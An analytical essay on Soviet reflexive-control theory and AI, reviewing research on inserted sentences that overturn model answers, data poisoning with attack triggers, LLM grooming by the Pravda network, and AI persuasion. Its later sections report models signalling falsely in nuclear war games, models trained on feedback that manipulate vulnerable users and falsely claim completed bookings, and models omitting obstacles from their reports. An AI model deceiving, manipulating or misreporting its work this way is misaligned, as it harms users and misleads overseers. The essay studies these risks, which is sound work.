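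With up to ten attempts per question, the attacks overturned an average of 54.9% of correct answers from proprietary models and 80.0% from open-weight models. Trying sentences on the target first clearly helps, but an attacker can often succeed without doing so. When the attacking model had to choose a single sentence without trying it on its target, it overturned between 27% and 57% of correct answers to the biomedical questions across ten models, compared with 48% to 94% when it could try up to ten sentences.

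The code results are weaker evidence than the biomedical results. Before the attack, the open-weight models judged only 54.4% of the code samples correctly, which is little better than guessing because half of the samples had flaws. A lucky guess is easier to overturn than a well-founded judgment. On the biomedical questions, the proprietary models were right 71.4% of the time, and the attacks overturned 57.8% of those correct answers. In a smaller test, the chosen sentences also worked much better than neutral restatements of the same evidence, so the errors weren't just random variation.

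Y can respond with secrecy. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council and NATO's chief scientist, Kunertova (2026) advises the alliance to make its sensitive AI unexplainable to adversaries. At the ridge, secrecy would help Y a good deal, because X wouldn't know whether to plant two southern reports, five, or three along with a northern one.

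Y can also retrain his system so that what X learned about it no longer applies. This works less well if a deception that fools one system also fools another. The single-attempt results suggest that language models share weaknesses, which retraining might not remove. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, 2025) proposes testing decision-support agents for this problem before anyone relies on them.

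### Reaching the inputs

In war, much of the data about an enemy comes from the enemy. X decides where his tanks drive and what his officers discuss over the radio, so he can influence the data Y's program receives without hacking anything. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists deception among the causes of skewed data. It also notes that combat data is scarce, which gives Y less to compare a suspicious report against.

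An opponent can also act earlier, by corrupting the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. In Lefebvre's terms, this changes the target's doctrine, or rule for deciding, whereas a planted report changes its picture of the situation. Ionov described this kind of change in 1995 as "influence on the decision algorithm." Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that poisoning could teach a military system subtly wrong behavior, and that tampering could make it attack allied forces in response to a particular trigger. They write that researchers have observed such failures in experiments, but they don't say how often the attacks succeeded.

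The effect of planted evidence has been measured better. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent 4,800 false claims from genuine news articles, then to write and polish evidence for each claim. Seven models rated their belief in the claims on a scale from 1 to 5. The fabricated evidence raised their ratings by an average of 93.0%. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91.

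The effect on the models' advice matters more for reflexive control than the ratings do. In 29% of cases, the models replaced cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, with riskier advice, such as acting immediately. This is close to reflexive control, but the researchers measured a general shift toward risk and did not try to steer the models toward a decision chosen in advance.

They also tested a defense in which another model assesses what the evidence might be meant to achieve before the first model uses it. This consistently reduced the effect. The defense resembles a step up in Lefebvre's rank of reflection, because the system now accounts for what someone else wants it to conclude.

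Checking whether each statement is true would offer less protection. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, one model reviewed the biomedical evidence that had already misled it. In 83.1% of these cases, it judged the added sentence to be supported by the source and failed to identify it as the addition.

The Forge recommends combining independent kinds of sensors, so that an attack on one doesn't disable the whole system. A plywood tank may fool a camera but not a microphone that picks up engine noise. X can add loudspeakers, but each extra sensor gives him another detail to get right. This only works if the sensors are independent, since three programs that read the same planted report supply only one piece of evidence.

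### Many copies, one mistake

If a hundred officers see the same dummy tanks, a few may become suspicious because they have used dummy tanks themselves. But units that run the same program with the same data may all make the same mistake, so X has to find a successful deception only once.

Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Hu and colleagues had three different models debate cases in which the added sentence had already misled one of them. They arranged for half of the teams to start with the right answer. After the debate, 23.7% of those teams had switched to a wrong answer, while only 4.7% of the teams that started wrong had corrected themselves, so the error rate rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. The researchers suggest that the models reinforced one another's mistake because they had all read the same sentence.

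Human staffs can behave in much the same way. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies used fake equipment, double agents and a fictitious army under General Patton to convince the German command that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept their reserves there even after the landings had begun. Many of their officers could have objected, but they shared the same expectations and much of the same intelligence.

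### The person who approves the decision

A human who must approve each recommendation could catch some of these errors. Rosen and Anderson-Samways doubt this is enough, because the system has already chosen which options the human sees. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Officers may also have personal reasons to accept it. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that a commander who trusts his own judgment and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say that he used the most advanced tool available. It cites a study in which people who relied too heavily on AI were more inclined to "pass the buck" and spent less time evaluating explanations. This makes deference plausible, but it doesn't establish how often officers would approve a recommendation that an enemy had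 planted. That rate matters because X's deception would work half as often if Y's staff rejected half of the program's bad recommendations.

Time pressure makes checking harder. Kunertova warns that hurried decision-makers may rely more heavily on compromised outputs, and The Forge adds that a human check can take away the speed that made the system attractive. The conflict between checking and speed is sharpest in air defense, where seconds can matter. Y's reserve at the ridge has to be in place before the attack, so his staff may have hours to check where the two southern reports came from.

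### Are people harder to steer?

Kunertova argues that military AI doesn't create new kinds of vulnerabilities. Her study, based on interviews and a closed workshop in Washington, found that humans are the most vulnerable element of a military AI system, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power. This finding rests on expert opinion rather than measurement. Some of the weaknesses she lists, such as falling for phishing emails, have more to do with breaking into a system than with steering its decisions.

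Experiments provide evidence that people can be steered. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built automated opponents using neural network models of how people learn and choose. These opponents could shape a person's choices in particular tasks toward a pattern selected in advance. Human experts also judged 89.5% of Wan and colleagues' fabricated evidence credible. But the experts rated the evidence while the models rated the claims, so the results don't show which group is easier to deceive. A fair comparison would give officers and AI systems the same planted reports and count how often each made the decision the controller wanted.

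Without that comparison, we can't say that AI systems are especially easy to steer. One important difference from a human commander, though, is that X can rehearse against a copy of the software. According to an article in War on the Rocks, commanders have often hesitated to gamble on deception because it diverts effort and resources from direct attack, and is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. At the ridge, X needed to know whether his deception would work more than 4 times in 11. He can't fight the same general a thousand times to find out, but he could run a thousand trials against a stolen program. This would still give only an estimate, because Y may have changed the program or given his staff the power to overrule it.

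### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a suspected attempt to influence AI systems through their sources. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, and in February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models that run chatbots.

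The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually without endorsing the claim. The researchers also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation.

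These criticisms are serious, but the two percentages don't measure the same thing. Alyukov and colleagues took only five of their questions from NewsGuard, and three others were about broad claims that reputable media had already debunked. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site answered narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories. The researchers therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which a chatbot can find little reliable information, rather than to successful grooming.

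Alyukov and colleagues reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would have appeared in answers to broad questions too. This doesn't follow, because a sensible controller would publish where he has the least competition. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids for this purpose, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create such gaps deliberately. A data void can therefore explain why a chatbot repeated a story, but it doesn't show whether anyone planned it.

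Even if Moscow did plan it, the network is a poor example of reflexive control so far. Repeating a false story isn't a decision, and nobody has identified a decision that the answers were supposed to produce. Alyukov and colleagues think ordinary users are unlikely to ask the narrow questions that brought up Pravda sites, but military analysts often ask narrow questions. If Y's staff ask an AI system which brigade moved into a particular valley last night, the system may find little reliable information, and X may have supplied most of what it does find.

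## Can AI systems practice reflexive control themselves?

X could also give his own side of the work to a machine. To send Y's reserve to the wrong side of the ridge, an AI system would need five abilities:

| Ability | At the ridge |
|---|---|
| Modeling the target | Estimating what Y believes, what he wants and how he decides |
| Choosing the decision | Working out that X gains most if Y guards the south |
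| Composing the grounds | Writing a "lost" order that names the southern town |
| Delivering them | Getting the order to an officer whom Y trusts |
| Hiding the purpose | Keeping Y from wondering why the order was so easy to find |

A system can have some of these abilities and lack the rest. A program can forge a convincing order without knowing anything about Y, or predict Y perfectly but have no way to reach him. The source of the aim also matters. Human operators can use AI as a tool within their own plan, or tell it to manipulate someone and let it choose the method. Training can also reward manipulation that nobody asked for.

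### Machines that outguess people

Lefebvre's circle was interested early on in machines that could practice reflexive control. Vladimir Lepskiy, a member of Lefebvre's research group in Moscow, writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Subject-Oriented Control Paradigms* (Lepskiy, 2021) that researchers built automata that could outplay people in conflicts by exploiting their stereotyped ways of reflecting, even without knowing the people's goals. He gives this only one sentence, which cites a 1973 book by Lefebvre but doesn't describe the games, the players or the scores.

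Semenov (2017), who spoke at Lefebvre's seminar in the 1970s, writes in *Полифоническая персонология В.А. Лефевра* that Lefebvre's work made it possible, in simulated conflicts, to outplay an opponent who followed classical game theory. But the theory guarantees a player a minimum result however well his opponent understands him, so Lefebvre's methods could only have beaten someone who misapplied it or had the wrong figures.

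Predicting a person's choices is also different from steering them. In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon at Bell Labs built machines that played matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two hidden choices match and the other wins if they differ. The machines recorded a player's habits, such as switching sides after a loss, and played on the assumption that he would repeat them. They usually won, but they only predicted choices that people were going to make anyway. It is unclear from Lepskiy's sentence whether the Soviet automata did more than predict.

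*Recurrent and multi-layer neural networks playing Even-Odd* (2020) treats a similar guessing game as a contest in reflection. It assumes that the winner needs a rank of reflection exactly one higher than the loser's, which is consistent with what happened at the ridge when X was two steps ahead.

### The inverse task

Lefebvre returned to the subject of control in his reflexive game theory, set out in lectures published in 2009. The theory is meant to predict what a member of a group will choose and to find out how others could control that choice. Semenov says it is based on a ban on egoism, which means that members may not harm the group as a whole while pursuing their own goals. The theory therefore suits cooperative groups, such as committees, better than opposing armies.

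Tarasenko's "inverse task", described in *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory* (2010), works backward from the choice a controller wants a subject to make and computes the influences that leave the subject no other choice.

His two-action example is abstract, so let a be a commander who can send his reserve south (α), send scouts north (β), do both, or do neither. His deputy, b, is his ally. Both are in conflict with c, a liaison officer from another service. The letters b and c also stand for the actions that each of them urges on the commander. The theory writes alliance as multiplication, which keeps only the actions two sets share, and conflict as addition, which keeps every action in either set. The group is therefore ab + c. Lefebvre adds a term for the way members reflect on these relationships, but in this group it comes out empty, so the commander's decision equation is

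a = ab + c.

Tarasenko splits the right-hand side into a part that applies to actions the commander chooses and a part that applies to actions he doesn't choose, written ā:

a = (b + c)a + cā.

The equation holds for any choice that includes everything in c and nothing outside b + c, so the commander does whatever the liaison officer urges and may add anything his deputy urges.

Now suppose someone wants him to send the reserve south and do nothing else. Both limits must then equal {α}:

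b + c = {α} and c = {α}.

The liaison officer must urge α, and the deputy must urge α or nothing. If the deputy urges sending scouts instead, the commander may send the reserve alone or send both, so the controller can no longer guarantee the decision.

In some groups the equation has no solution, a state known in the theory as frustration. If the commander were allied with both men while they were in conflict with each other, and both urged only scouts, no choice would satisfy his equation. The same algebra could therefore be used to find ways to paralyze a target, which Chotikul calls "destructive" reflexive control.

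A computer can solve these equations instantly, since each influence has only four possible values. But all the psychology is in the equation, which is strange. In it, the commander obeys the man he is in conflict with but treats his ally's advice as optional. It leaves out whether an attack is actually coming from the south, which Lefebvre's 1960s notation included. A controller can use it to work out what the deputy must urge, but not how to get the deputy to urge it.

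*Modeling multistage decision processes with Reflexive Game Theory* (Tarasenko, 2012) addresses that last gap with a preliminary meeting that settles what each person will argue for later. In its example, a company director favors a moderate marketing strategy, two of his advisers favor an aggressive one, and a third favors a soft one. The director is in conflict with all three. At the preliminary meeting, the two advisers who favored the aggressive strategy switch to the moderate one. At the final meeting, all three advisers choose the moderate strategy if the director presses for it. But this result follows from the equation, which makes whatever he urges the minimum that each adviser must accept. The example is hypothetical, so it can't show that people behave this way.

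Tarasenko intended the controller to be a machine from the start. In his 2010 paper, he wanted robots to keep people from taking dangerous risks. A robot must not use force, so it would apply the inverse task and let people reach the safe choice as if it were their own. Vasiliev, Kazakov and Tarakanov, from a Russian Air Force academy, proposed an algorithm that finds the controlling side's best strategy in *Game-theoretical modeling of confrontation between the parties based on the reflexive control* (2018). Choosing the decision to aim for is the easiest of the five abilities to automate, provided someone supplies an accurate model of the target.

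### Persuasion with little knowledge of the target

Language models are already good at composing grounds for other people's decisions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The researchers told the models to persuade, so the aim came from humans. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

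Tailoring the arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. This is the study's most important result for reflexive control, because Lefebvre's controller succeeds by understanding his particular target. The models persuaded people effectively without understanding much about them as individuals, so they do not yet practice reflexive control in Lefebvre's sense.

The study also measured opinions, which can shift without changing a decision. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. These shifts are large for political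 persuasion, but they change the votes only of people who were already close to the middle.

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues came closer to measuring control in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Their 1,242 participants included quiz takers who earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a paid human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. When the assigned answer was wrong, quiz takers chose it about 46% of the time with the AI and about 35% of the time with a human. They also scored worse than people who took the quiz alone.

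This experiment supplies much of the evidence that the famous Russian cases lack, and the decision cost the target money. But the researchers chose the answer the AI would push and provided the chat window, so the AI only had to come up with reasons for it and hide its purpose. A quiz taker with a few minutes and no colleagues to consult is also much easier to mislead than a general with a staff.

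The automated opponents that Dezfouli and colleagues built, described in the previous section, model their targets better, but they steered people only in simple, repeated tasks that produced plenty of data about each choice. No comparable experiment has combined this kind of modeling with a language model's fluency to steer a realistic military decision.

### Nuclear crises between models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested whether language models would model and mislead each other. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match.

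The models reasoned in writing about what their opponents believed and how they would respond. But Payne's procedure required a forecast every turn, so we can't tell from the games whether the models would have done this unprompted. The models also sometimes announced intentions that they didn't mean to carry out, which is more telling because nobody had told them to deceive.

Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had signaled while the stakes were low, then went further than its signals once the crisis escalated. At the ridge, this would be like X keeping his word for weeks so that Y learns to rely on it, which in Lefebvre's terms is planting a doctrine. The pattern alone doesn't prove that the model planned this, since a model that just became more aggressive under pressure would behave the same way.

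The signals also often failed to produce the decisions that a leader in a crisis normally wants. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. A false signal might still have made an opponent prepare for the wrong move, but showing that this was control would require comparing what the opponent did with what it would have done after an honest signal. Twenty-one games between three models, all since replaced by newer ones, are too few to settle the matter.

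### A research center in Latin America

In experiments, the researchers deliver the AI's message, but in a real operation someone has to get it to the target from a source the target believes.

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a Russian influence operation. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators ran a front research center in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the operation's claims spread so far that officials publicly denied them.

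The operators used ChatGPT here as a tool to help compose the grounds. They also ran the center, which gave the material a respectable local source and hid where it came from. Nothing in the account suggests that ChatGPT picked the targets, predicted how they would react or decided what they should do. Forged leaks are much older than chatbots, and AI mainly makes them easier to produce in good Spanish.

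The denials prove that the claims reached officials, but not that anyone made a decision the operators wanted. The local staff fit the definition of reflexive control better. If they really were unwitting, a false picture of their employer led them to do useful work for the operators while acting for their own reasons. In that case, people would have exercised the reflexive control, and they would not have needed AI to do it.

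OpenAI described an Iranian operation at the same time, and it too depended on a credible source. The operation used seven invented journalists to get nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Its AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

AI accounts can sometimes get people to listen without such a front. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Some accounts claimed invented personal histories, including work as a trauma counselor. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no user said they suspected AI had written them. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after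 the forum's moderators objected to the deception. The result is good evidence that AI can pass as human, but its persuasiveness may not carry over to other settings, because the forum's users had come there to be persuaded.

### Manipulation that nobody ordered

The operators in Latin America had a goal in mind, but a model can also learn to manipulate because manipulation earns it a reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from users simulated by another language model. The settings included a therapy chatbot and a booking assistant.

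The models reliably learned to game the feedback. A booking assistant claimed to have made a reservation when the booking system had failed. In one conversation, a therapy chatbot encouraged a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and treated everyone else properly.

This is the closest that training alone has come to reflexive control. The models distinguished between targets, gave the vulnerable ones grounds for a particular response, and behaved well enough with the others that the problem was hard to notice. Further safety training and the use of other models to filter out harmful replies helped in some settings but made matters worse in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

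The experiment only partly resembles reflexive control. Telling gullible users from cautious ones takes a far cruder model than one of a commander's beliefs, goals and doctrine. The training procedure also fixed the target decision, which was always a favorable rating. The users were simulated, and a simulated addict may be more willing than a real one to rate a chatbot highly for encouraging a relapse. Still, the experiment shows that a system can learn targeted manipulation without anyone designing it or asking for it.

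### Is AI deception reflexive control?

Researchers who study AI deception often leave intentions out of the definition. In *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that differs from the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model produces unfounded statements but gains nothing from the reader's response.

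Much of this resembles Lefebvre's theory, in which the target also reasons correctly from the information he receives. But reflexive control can also work through honest information, which leaves no difference between the two sides' beliefs. A model could also meet the survey's definition but not Lefebvre's if it misled a user in a way that happened to benefit the model, without first choosing the decision it wanted the user to make or having any idea of how that user thinks.

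A finding that OpenAI published in November 2026 falls near this boundary. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did about as well on most other alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

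An omission can steer someone as well as a lie can. A manager who doesn't know that a file was missing may approve a report he would otherwise have sent back. If approval counts as a benefit to the model, the omission may qualify as deception under the survey's definition. Calling it reflexive control would also require evidence that the model didn't mention the missing file because of how the manager would respond. It might instead have learned to write tidy summaries. OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduced the omissions. That is consistent with a bad reporting habit, but an instruction could also restrain a model that was seeking approval.

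Researchers could separate these explanations by varying who reads the model's report. If the model mentioned the missing file to an engineer who was going to check the work, but not to a manager who would approve it unread, it would be tailoring its disclosures to the target. If it didn't mention the missing file to either, carelessness would be the better explanation.

### Steering hackers

Defenders can use the same ideas. In *Unlikely Bedfellows?* (2025), Pappa and Dirie imagine a hacker who has broken into a small charity's network. The defenders generate artificial traffic from many devices to one machine so that it looks important. The hacker concludes that it is important and attacks it, but the machine is a honeypot, a decoy that lets the defenders record his methods. The plan relies on a layout that looks ordinary to him, because he is less likely to question what he expected to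 see.

This fits the theory well, since the defenders choose the hacker's next move and supply the evidence for it. But Pappa and Dirie present it as a scenario and didn't test it on anyone. The scenario doesn't require AI, although a language model could make the decoy's files and messages more convincing.

Lepskiy suggests that AI could help the target of reflexive control. In his proposal, a set of specialized programs would advise a negotiator by recognizing which of 36 traditional Chinese stratagems the other side is using and recommending a response. Like the suspicious program at the ridge, these programs might also mistake an honest offer for a stratagem.
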